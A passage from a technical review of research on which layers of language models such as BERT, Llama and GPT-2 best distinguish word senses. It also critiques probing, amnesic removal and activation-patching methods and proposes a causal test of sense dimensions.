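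| Model | Layers | Best layer, English | Score | Best layer, Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 large | 24 | 12 | 25.3 | 15 | 6.8 |
| BERT large | 24 | 15 | 20.8 | – | – |
| RoBERTa large | 24 | 21 | 13.0 | 15 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 9 | 9.6 | 6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48 | 15.8 | 29 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 16.9 | 23 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 6 | 16.9 | 24 | 6.7 |
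| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8 | 14.0 | 10 | 6.9 |

The English results for Llama 3 agree with those for Llama 2. GPT-2 is also a decoder, but its best layers are near the top, and in the two largest GPT-2 models the last layer was best. The last layer's result may partly be an artefact, because common software applies a final normalisation step only to that layer's vectors.

In Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B's best layer is 24 instead of 6. However, Ma and colleagues describe Llama's Chinese curves as peaking in the lower to middle layers and then levelling off, which doesn't match the best layers in their own table. The most likely explanation is that the early peak and the later plateau are almost equally high, in which case it matters little that layer 24 scored highest.

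### A dip in the middle of Gemma 3

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 3 12B, a decoder released in 2025. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors to predict the 1,000 most frequent WordNet senses in SemCor. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in the second half of the network, but the later layers never did better than the early ones. The base and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

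Scott and colleagues found nearly the opposite in three other decoders, where a word's two senses were most distinct in the middle layers.

The dip may arise because the candidates include senses of other words, as in the matching task of Loureiro and colleagues. If only one sense of a word is on the list, identifying the word is enough to choose correctly. Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to recover the word itself from each layer, and these did worst at around the same middle depth. The dip could therefore reflect a loss of information about the word's identity but not its sense. Repeating the test with only the target word's senses as candidates would settle this.

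### BETO and the parts of a BERT layer

Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, wrote 812 pairs of short Spanish sentences about 102 ambiguous nouns. The sentences in a pair differ by little more than one modifier. *Aceite de oliva* (olive oil) and *aceite de cocina* (cooking oil) count as the same sense, and *aceite de motor* (motor oil) as a different one. The study's main model was BETO, a Spanish BERT with 12 layers. Layer 6 was the best layer for predicting whether the senses matched from the distance between the noun's two vectors.

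Rivière and colleagues also asked 131 people to rate how related the two uses were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Distances in layer 12 of BETO explained 36% of the variation in the average ratings, the most of any layer, but layer 7 explained 35%, so the choice among the upper layers hardly matters on this measure. Whether the two uses had the same dictionary sense explained 61% on its own.

The study then compared how well distances in 12 encoders matched the ratings. In the BERT and RoBERTa models, the match improved across the layers up to a point and then levelled off, while in the ALBERT models it fell again in the last layers. Adding a full stop to each sentence also improved the match, especially in the RoBERTa family.

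Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, took three vectors from each layer of the 12-layer BERT: the output of the attention heads, the activations inside the feed-forward network that follows, and the layer's final output. The average similarity between two senses of a word was 0.63 after attention, 0.73 in the feed-forward network and 0.86 in the final output. The last figure is probably highest because skip connections carry the word's earlier vector forward. The final outputs had a similarity of 0.52 to the word's layer 0 vector, compared with 0.01 for the attention outputs.

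Low similarity alone doesn't show that a vector separates senses, so Vijayakumar and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the sense. For short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", where the ambiguous word was always the second word, accuracy was highest in the middle and upper layers. For longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, accuracy was about the same in every layer.

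The researchers conclude that BERT's layer pattern doesn't carry over to longer contexts, but their tests could hardly have shown this. Some senses were far more common than others in the longer sentences, so a classifier could do fairly well in any layer by choosing the common ones. To correct for this, they made a smaller set with one sentence per sense, and accuracy was very poor. But when a sense's only sentence is in the test set, the classifier has no example of that sense to learn from.

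### The results side by side

| Study | Model | Data | Measure | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 (32 layers) | 1,400 English sentence pairs | Accuracy of a cosine threshold | 11, or 8 with repeated sentences |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT (24) | Same | Same | 22 |
| Ma and colleagues | BERT (24) | English homonyms | Difference in angles | 15 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | English and Chinese homonyms | Same | 6 and 24 |
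| Rivière and colleagues | BETO (12) | 812 Spanish sentence pairs | Same or different sense, from distance | 6 |
| Rivière and colleagues | BETO (12) | Same | Match with human ratings | 12, with 7 almost equal |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | BERT (12) | Short English sentences | Linear classifier | Middle and upper |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | SemCor, 1,000 senses | Linear classifier | Early, with a dip in the middle |

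### Why the studies disagree

The training objective probably affects which layer separates senses best, but it doesn't predict the best layer of a new model. A decoder's last layer has to predict the next word, so it makes sense for the vector of *bank* to lose information about *bank* near the top. Llama fits this explanation, but GPT-2 has the same objective and its best layers for English are in the top third. BERT and RoBERTa both learn to fill in blanks, yet Ma and colleagues found that their best layers were six apart.

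Llama 2 processes each word using only the context to its left. Repeating each sentence, so that the second copy could draw on the full sentence, raised accuracy from 63.6% to 68.1%, so missing context on the right accounts for much of the model's low score. It doesn't explain why accuracy peaks in an early layer. With repeated sentences, the best layer moved from 11 to 8 for standardised vectors and from 6 to 9 for raw ones, and accuracy still fell in the upper layers.

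A decoder can sometimes identify a word's sense from only the words to its left. *ICA Lens* (2026) gives an example in which the vectors for *bank* in GPT-2 Small's later layers contain components related to finance and companies. But Ma and colleagues didn't repeat each sentence in the input, so their finding that small encoders beat much larger decoders may largely reflect how often the clue came after the word.

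The best layer depends on the measure. The 24-layer BERT did best at layer 15 on angles, layer 22 on WiC and layer 23 in the nearest-centroid test by Loureiro and colleagues. RoBERTa did best at layer 21 on angles and layer 15 in the centroid test, so its best layer is later than BERT's on the first measure but earlier on the second.

These measures can rank layers differently. The difference in angles ignores how much the individual angles vary. Suppose that in one layer vectors are on average 40 degrees apart within a sense and 50 degrees apart across senses, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. In another layer the averages are 20 and 26 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The first layer has the higher score, 10 against 6, but the second makes it much easier to tell whether a pair shares a sense. The WiC test applies one threshold to all words, so a layer scores lower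 if some words' vectors vary more than others', even if each word's senses are well separated.

The best layer can also depend on the kinds of senses in the test. Ma and colleagues used unrelated meanings, while many of WordNet's senses are close. This difference may matter less than expected, since Scott and colleagues found the same peak in the middle layers for related and unrelated meanings. Part of speech has a clearer effect. Homonyms with a noun and a verb meaning, such as *fly*, had higher disambiguation scores than homonyms whose meanings are both nouns or both verbs. In English, this advantage was almost always greatest in a layer below the one with the best overall score, so a test with many noun–verb pairs will tend to favour lower layers.

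The best layer can depend on which token's vector is used. In Llama 2, it was layer 8 for the word itself and layer 21 for the colon after the prompt. The choice also matters when a word is split into several pieces. In a decoder, the first piece's vector can't contain information about later pieces, so averaging the vectors dilutes the information in the last one. Liu, Ma and Rivière and their colleagues all average the pieces, so averaging doesn't explain the differences among their results, but it could affect a comparison with a study that uses only the first or last piece.

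A program can also pick the wrong piece. Marques and colleagues warn that a search for matching pieces may fail because, in some vocabularies, a word is written differently at the start of a text than in the middle. They recommend locating the word by its character positions in the original sentence.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They tested ten models, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive a word is. They presented each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the resulting vectors. Switching between these methods changed the results about as much as switching between models.

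The study concerns words rather than senses, so its best layers don't transfer directly to *bank*, but its results are still a reason to be cautious about the last layer. When Tikhomirova and Wulff subtracted the score that a probe got with shuffled labels, the last layer wasn't the best for any property in any model. The subtraction also reduced the share of the encoders' best results found in the last fifth of the layers from 30% to 7%.

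### Choosing a layer on held-out data

The safest method is to choose the layer on a development set and then evaluate it once on the test set. Liu and colleagues used development data to set their thresholds, but it is unclear whether they also used it to choose the layers.

The development set has to be large enough. Suppose two layers differ in whether they get the answer right on 18% of words, and neither layer is really better. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

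√(0.18 / number of words)

The standard error of a layer's accuracy is 2.0 points on the 455 words of SemEval-07, the smallest set in the standard collection, and 0.35 points on the 14,645 words that Loureiro and colleagues used. With SemEval-07 alone, choosing between two layers that are a point apart is little better than chance. If the layer is meant to work for new words, all sentences for a given word should be in the same data split.

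A study of sense dimensions also needs to choose its layer by a criterion that doesn't favour its own method. Researchers could choose the layer where complete vectors disambiguate best and only then run sense weight training. Choosing the layer where masking helps most would bias the test towards finding that masking helps.

Reporting only the best layer leaves out useful information, even when that layer was chosen with a good development set. Marques and colleagues recommend measuring every layer, because a study that looks only at the last one would miss a peak in the middle. Measuring every layer also shows whether the best one is much better than the rest. In the study by Tikhomirova and Wulff, vectors from words in context kept 80% to 90% of the best score over much of the network. In such a case, it is more accurate to report a range of layers than a single best layer.

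To compare models with different numbers of layers, Ma and colleagues divide the layer number by the total, so layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B is at 19% depth. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models (2026)* describes instead dividing each model into four bands of layers and averaging the vectors in each band. This leaves four results per model to compare, but it can obscure a peak that spans only a few layers.

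### Mixing all the layers

One can also avoid choosing. Peters and colleagues designed ELMo so that each task could learn its own mixture of the three layers. For word k, the mixture is

ELMo_k = γ (s₀ h_k,0 + s₁ h_k,1 + s₂ h_k,2)

where h_k,j is the word's vector in layer j and γ scales the whole result. The weights s come from three trainable numbers w:

s_j = exp(w_j) / (exp(w₀) + exp(w₁) + exp(w₂))

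This makes the weights positive and sum to 1. If training ends with w = (0, 1, 2), the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the top layer contributes most. Training adjusts w and γ together with the task's classifier and leaves the language model unchanged. γ does not affect cosine similarity.

The same formula works for any number of layers. For a 24-layer BERT, it has 25 weights, including one for layer 0, which is few enough to learn from a modest training set. Loureiro and colleagues instead base the weights on each layer's score, which requires testing each layer once but no training.

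The weights don't measure how much sense information each layer contains. If the vectors in layer 1 are ten times as long as those in layer 2, equal weights produce a mixture that is almost entirely layer 1. Neighbouring layers also have similar vectors, so training can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the result.

Mixing layers suits a disambiguation system better than a search for sense dimensions. Dimension 300 of the mixture is a weighted sum of dimension 300 in every layer. If that dimension is high for the riverside *bank* in one layer and low in another, the two can cancel out. You also couldn't tell from a high weight in SWT which layer it came from.

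### How the best of 96 results inflates a small gain

The largest gain that Jiang and colleagues report is 3 points, for the last layer of the larger BERT. They tried four mask sizes "to find the best threshold" and describe no development set, so with 24 layers in that model they had 96 possible results to choose from.

An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can add. Suppose masking really improves every layer by 0.3 points, whatever the mask size. Suppose also that each mask changes whether the answer is right for 18% of the 7,253 test words. By the formula above, the measured gain then has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The best of n independent results is on average

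0.3 + c × 0.5

where c is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve.

| Results to choose from | c | Average best gain |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one mask size | 0 | 0.3 |
| One layer, four mask sizes | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| 24 layers, one mask size | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 24 layers, four mask sizes | 2.49 | 1.5 |

If the 96 results were independent, picking the best one would make the gain look five times as large as it is. Real results aren't independent, because neighbouring layers are similar and a 10% mask includes everything in the 5% mask. If the 96 behaved like ten independent results, the best gain would average about 1.1 points, which is still nearly four times the true value.

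Selection has probably inflated the 3-point gain, but it may not account for all of it. If masking had no real effect, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.2 points for the best of 96 to average 3. The choice of test words contributes only about 0.5 points in this example. The rest would have to come from the random search for masks, and there is no way to know how much that adds without repeated runs.

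A control with random masks would also have to repeat the whole search, each time recording only the best gain over all 24 layers and four mask sizes.

The simpler remedy is to choose the layer and mask size on half of the test words and measure the gain on the other half. In the example, the measured gain would average 0.3 whichever combination was chosen. But its standard deviation on half the words is 0.7, so a gain of 0.3 would be indistinguishable from zero. Detecting it at two standard deviations would take about 80,000 test words, eleven times as many as the standard collection has.

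## Do these probes measure what the model uses?

Sense weight training masks dimensions in copied vectors after the language model has run, so a lower score shows only that the classifier relied on those dimensions.

A probe can also detect information that the rest of the model does not use. Suppose two occurrences of *bank* have the vectors (1, 5) and (−1, 5), where the first number differs by sense, and the next layer uses these vectors only through 0 × (first number) + 2 × (second number), which is 10 in both cases. A probe would separate the senses perfectly, but the difference would not affect anything later in the model.

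### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy partly reflects what the probe itself has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for part-of-speech tagging in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag every time the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for layer 1 of ELMo.

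| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but over 20 points better on random ones, so it uses its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise.

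Selectivity also complicates the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe predicts part of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is lower on layer 1 (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy on the control task was therefore about 71 for layer 1 and 65 for layer 2. Word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which alone could explain that layer's small lead, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

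*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it is always one or the other, so the best strategy is to ignore the context. The original design is therefore useless for word senses, because every occurrence of *bank* would get the same random label and any probe would score 100%.

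A control for word-sense probes has to assign its random labels by something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design that would transfer well. Its probes predict whether inserting a vector from a model's written reasoning helps the model answer directly. Because vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, one control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For *bank*, one could do the same with the position in the sentence or the preceding word, since both can differ between senses by accident.

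Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the least selective under a control task and the opposite in another test. The paper questions the assumption that a model's vectors can't already contain what the control task requires. The vectors do contain word identity, which is most of what the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how much information it takes to transmit the probe together with the labels, so a probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score. None of these methods tests whether the model uses what the probe finds.

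### Features that the task didn't require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a chosen feature could not help. For one version, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the answers. They trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

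| Feature | Ordinary training pairs | Pairs where the feature never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

These are probe accuracies for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence, and guessing would score 50. The probe found the features about equally well whether or not they could help with the task.

Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 in the same kind of LSTM. So a probe may detect information that came from earlier training and that later training did not push the model to discard.

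The result doesn't transfer directly to BERT, which is trained to predict words. Knowing which sense of *bank* a text uses should help with that, so BERT probably makes some use of sense. But a probe can detect a sense from several layers and many directions, and BERT may use only some of them.

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found that a model used some of the information in its steering vectors but not all of it. Researchers extract these vectors from a language model and add them back to change its output. Editing the part that encodes verb bias, a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another, shifted the model's preferences between structures. The vectors also encoded error signals that could in theory drive learning from examples in the prompt, but the model's output didn't depend on them.

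### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to find the property, then removed each direction w that it used (scaled to length 1) by projection:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

The new vector h′ has no component along w. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

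The table gives results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT. Before any removal, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94%, because the word it had to predict was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
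| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, yet removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing basic part of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish much. The first row shows little about whether the model uses that property, since removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing to predict from.

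"Unused" here means unused at the last layer when the model can see the word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. With the word hidden, removing the phrase-end information had the largest effect at layer 6.

For part of speech, too, the layer that mattered most differed from the layer where a probe did best. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. With the word visible, a probe scored above 80% in every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. If the same is true of word senses, finding that layer 23 of the larger BERT disambiguates best doesn't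 show that BERT relies on sense information there.

### What else the removal takes out

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of this study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, using the original removal method, INLP, and two methods that change the embeddings less. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE also uses the labels, and it provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict them. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

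| Method | Syntactic role | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there. But the random control was almost bound to do more damage, because it removed all or nearly all of the vector. For syntactic role it removed 779 random directions, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, which left nothing. For detailed part of speech it removed 765, which left three dimensions. INLP's own directions overlap, so removing the same number of them leaves more of the vector intact. The gentler methods remove at most 45 directions and give a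 much clearer comparison. With them, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions.

For a word with two senses, mean projection removes only one direction, the line between the two centroids. In the *bank* example, it moves both centroids, (3.5, 1.5) and (1, 3), to (1.59, 2.65), so nearest-centroid classification can no longer distinguish the senses.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) identifies a problem that random directions can't reveal. Suppose all the training sentences with the financial *bank* come from news and all the riverside ones from fiction. Their vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively, where the first number encodes sense and the second encodes genre. Either number separates the groups, but a classifier that maximizes the gap between them will weight both equally, because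 the groups are 2.83 apart along the diagonal and only 2 apart along either axis. Projecting out the diagonal turns both vectors into (0, 0), which removes genre as well as sense. If the model uses only genre to predict the next word, its predictions will get worse, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it uses sense.

Kumar and colleagues proved that such a classifier will use the second feature even when the first is sufficient and the two coincide only in the examples nearest the boundary. They also trained classifiers that couldn't have learned to use a certain concept, such as the presence of negation words, and applied INLP to remove it. This should have had no effect, but the classifier for contradictions between sentences fell to chance accuracy whenever negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the labels used to train INLP.

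Mean projection has the same weakness, since the line between the centroids in the news and fiction example is also the diagonal. A comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a direction that includes genre matters more to this model than a random one. Fixing it requires data in which each sense of *bank* appears in the same mix of genres, sentence positions and grammatical forms, ideally in pairs of sentences that differ by a single word.

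### Attention heads that find the clue

*Start Making Sense(s)* tested Pythia models on sentence pairs of this kind, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". These models are decoders, so the study used only the 504 pairs in which the clue comes before the ambiguous noun. It used the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors to predict human relatedness ratings, and scored each model by the share of variation in the ratings that this distance explained. The score was 15% for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 52% for one with 410 million.

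In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 mostly attended to the previous word, which made it look like a disambiguation head when the clue came just before the noun. In that case, it directed 76% of its attention from the noun to the clue. When the researchers changed the text to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to *of*, while a second head in the same layer still attended to *friendly*. The larger model had several heads that found the clue at a distance, whether the clue was a noun or a verb.

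The researchers then disabled the parameters that determine where these heads attend, and compared the result with disabling other heads in the same layers. In the small model, disabling the target heads reduced explained variation by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the others, a large difference for a model that explains only 15%. In the larger model, the difference averaged about 0.1 points across layers and was zero in the best layer, probably because others among its 384 heads can do the same job.

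This is a causal test of how the vector for *lamb* comes to reflect the clue. It doesn't test whether the model later uses the difference, because the researchers measured the fit to human ratings rather than the predicted words. They also leave open whether the heads respond to ambiguity in particular or would do the same for "marinated pork".

### Swapping the whole vector for a word

Scott and colleagues did measure predictions. They studied GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, using homonyms and words whose meaning has expanded, such as *mouse*. For each pair of sentences, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors in every layer. They also used the "logit lens", which applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction of the next word.

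In a second experiment, they used activation patching. They replaced the target word's complete vector in one sentence with its vector from the other sentence, then ran the remaining layers. They counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The table shows the results for homonyms, with the patching figures averaged over both directions of the swap.

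| Model | Distance between senses (early, middle, late layers) | Top-ten words carried over (early, middle, late) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 78%, 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 31%, 76%, 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 24%, 68%, 95% |

The provisional predictions differed most in the late layers, after the distance had peaked. Scott and colleagues conclude from this that the late vectors still carry the distinction, but in a form that cosine similarity largely misses. They also conclude from patching that these vectors determine the output.

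The late patching figures are close to 100% by construction. After the last layer, the model computes the next-word probabilities only from the vector at the current position, so swapping that vector must swap the predictions, whether the vectors differ in sense, grammar or topic. The high figures also confirm that the researchers read the predictions directly after the target word. A swap after the last layer could not have changed the predictions at a later word, because no layer would be left to pass the information along.

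Swapping in the middle layers is a better test because the later layers can still attend to the earlier words of the receiving sentence, such as *steep* in "The steep bank", and could restore the original predictions, but they mostly don't. In GPT-2, the overlap rises from 34% to 78%. The 34% is probably overlap the two sentences already had, since the researchers kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40%. Much of what determines the next word is therefore already in the target word's vector by the middle of the network.

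But that need not be the word's sense. One of the pairs is "The deep well provides clean water" and "She sings well at every concert", where "well" is a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the other, so different words are likely to follow. Even when both uses are nouns, a complete vector contains everything the model has computed about the preceding text. Scott and colleagues didn't swap vectors between sentences that use a word in the same sense, such as "The steep bank" and "The muddy bank", which would have shown how much of the effect comes from context in general. They also replaced every dimension at once, so the experiment can't show which ones matter.

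### Clues that come too late

The paper illustrates its patching sentences with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Swapping the two vectors for *bank* in a decoder would do nothing, because the text up to that word is identical. This pair isn't in the paper's list of patching sentences, which has "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money" instead. The list of candidates includes pairs with identical beginnings, such as "The viral infection" and "The viral video", but none of the models' final sets contains them.

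Some of the sentence pairs in the first experiment are flawed. All three models' sets include "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs", and "They have a cast for acting" with "They have a cast for healing". The words up to the target are identical in each pair, so the distance between the two vectors is zero in every layer. These pairs should have failed the requirement that next-word predictions differ, unless the researchers checked it at a later position than the one they analysed. A few such pairs among more than 150 can't have produced the overall pattern. Other pairs have different words before the target but still no clue to its sense there, as in "The bank of the river was muddy", so the distances partly reflect wording rather than sense.

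The limitations section doesn't mention this. It covers the lack of an anisotropy correction, the known unreliability of the logit lens in some models, and the open question of whether a linear probe could still separate the senses in late layers. The discussion states that each word's vector "has already integrated the relevant context", which is false whenever the clue comes after the word.

A control in the paper also weakens the case for a peak in the middle. Scott and colleagues measured distances in Llama for words that keep their sense when the sentence is reordered, such as *cat* in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

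| Llama 3.2 3B | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same word, reordered sentence | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

The researchers point out that the homonyms are further apart in every layer. But the distances for the reordered sentences also rise in the middle and fall towards the end. Subtracting them from the homonym distances leaves a gap that is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there. These gaps are differences between medians from quite different sentences, so they don't prove that the early layers separate senses best, but they suggest that the middle peak in Llama reflects sensitivity to context of any kind.

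In their third experiment, Scott and colleagues zeroed one layer at a time. Zeroing an early layer eliminated nearly all of the distance between the senses in later layers of GPT-2 and Qwen, but at most 14% of it in Llama. The paper describes zeroing the layer's residual stream. If this was done at every position, later layers would receive identical input for both sentences and the distance would fall to zero in any model, so Llama's result doesn't fit that description.

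### Changing one direction or one dimension

Finding which part of a vector carries a word's sense requires changing that part and leaving the rest alone. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) comes closest to this for word meaning. Its method, ACROS, represents a word's influence on the output as several sense contributions, which one can strengthen separately. The test used 5,161 cases in which people had suggested substitutes for a word in a sentence, such as *story*, *piece*, *report* and *item* for *article*. Strengthening the right contribution made the human substitutes more likely, while controls that chose a contribution at random or by size stayed near chance. However, the edit reinforces the sense that already fits the sentence. A harder test would be to change a word's sense, for example from a financial *bank* to a riverside one.

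Single dimensions can also have recognisable effects, at least in some models. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes adding a constant to entry 1,957 of layer 21's activation vector at every word, after which the model wrote more about energy. These models limit how many entries are active at once, so their single dimensions are more likely than BERT's to have a clear meaning.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) has the best controls to copy. While the model is running, the study either pushes the vector along the direction that determines which language the model writes in, or projects that direction out. It then repeats the push with random directions of the same length, because otherwise a change in the output could come from just disturbing the model.

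### Joining dimension selection to a causal test

One could test SWT's dimensions by swapping only those dimensions between two sentences. Let a be the vector for *bank* in "The local bank" and b the vector in "The steep bank", both from the same layer of a decoder. For a set of dimensions S, the patched vector takes its values from b for the dimensions in S and from a for all others. Swapping in real values is better than setting the dimensions to zero, since Antverg and Belinkov found that zeroing dimensions often changes little even when they matter.

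The outcome should depend on sense as directly as possible. The researcher could list next words typical of each sense, such as *manager* and *branch* against *erosion* and *slope*, and compute

D = log(probability of the financial words) − log(probability of the riverside words)

The share of the effect that S carries over is then

T = (D with S swapped − D with no swap) / (D with everything swapped − D with no swap)

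Suppose D is 3 with no swap and −1 with all dimensions swapped. If swapping SWT's top 38 dimensions lowers D to 2.4, then T = 0.15. If swapping a random 38 lowers it to 2.8, then T = 0.05. SWT's dimensions would carry three times as much of the effect as random ones, but the other 85% would require swapping the remaining dimensions.

The same measure works for a direction. If d is the line between the two centroids, scaled to length 1, the patched vector is

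a + ((b − a) · d) d

This changes only the vector's component along d. If T were near 1 for the direction but near 0 for every small set of dimensions, that would mean the model uses word sense but spreads it over many coordinates.

The experiment would need these steps:

1. Collect sentences in which the clue comes before the target word, with several different clues for each sense and the same grammar throughout.
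2. Score the dimensions with SWT and with the variance ratio, and compute d, on one part of the sentences. Choose the layer on a second part and measure T on a third.
3. Compare SWT's dimensions with random sets of the same size and with random directions scaled so that the vector changes by the same amount. A few dimensions with very large values could otherwise win by disturbing the model more.
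4. Swap the same dimensions between two sentences with the same sense. D should hardly move.
5. Repeat the edit on words with one sense, such as *pork*. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) has a similar check, which compares the effect of an edit on ambiguous inputs and on clear versions of them.
6. Test every layer except the last few, where a complete swap works by construction.

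The word directly after *bank* often depends more on grammar than on sense. A later prediction, for example after "She paid the check in at the bank and asked the", gives a clearer choice between *teller* and other words, but the model can then also attend to *check* without going through *bank*. A small effect at this later position therefore wouldn't show that the vector for *bank* lacks the sense or that the model never uses it. Blocking attention from the later words to *check* would separate the two routes.

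The same applies to BERT, on which Jiang and colleagues ran SWT. One could hide a later word in the sentence, swap SWT's dimensions in the vector for *bank* and see how BERT's guesses for the hidden word change.

Another useful test is to swap every dimension except those in S. If swapping S produces most of the effect and swapping the rest produces little, the model depends on S in particular. If each swap produces most of the effect, the sense is encoded both in S and outside it, and SWT has found one of several sufficient sets.
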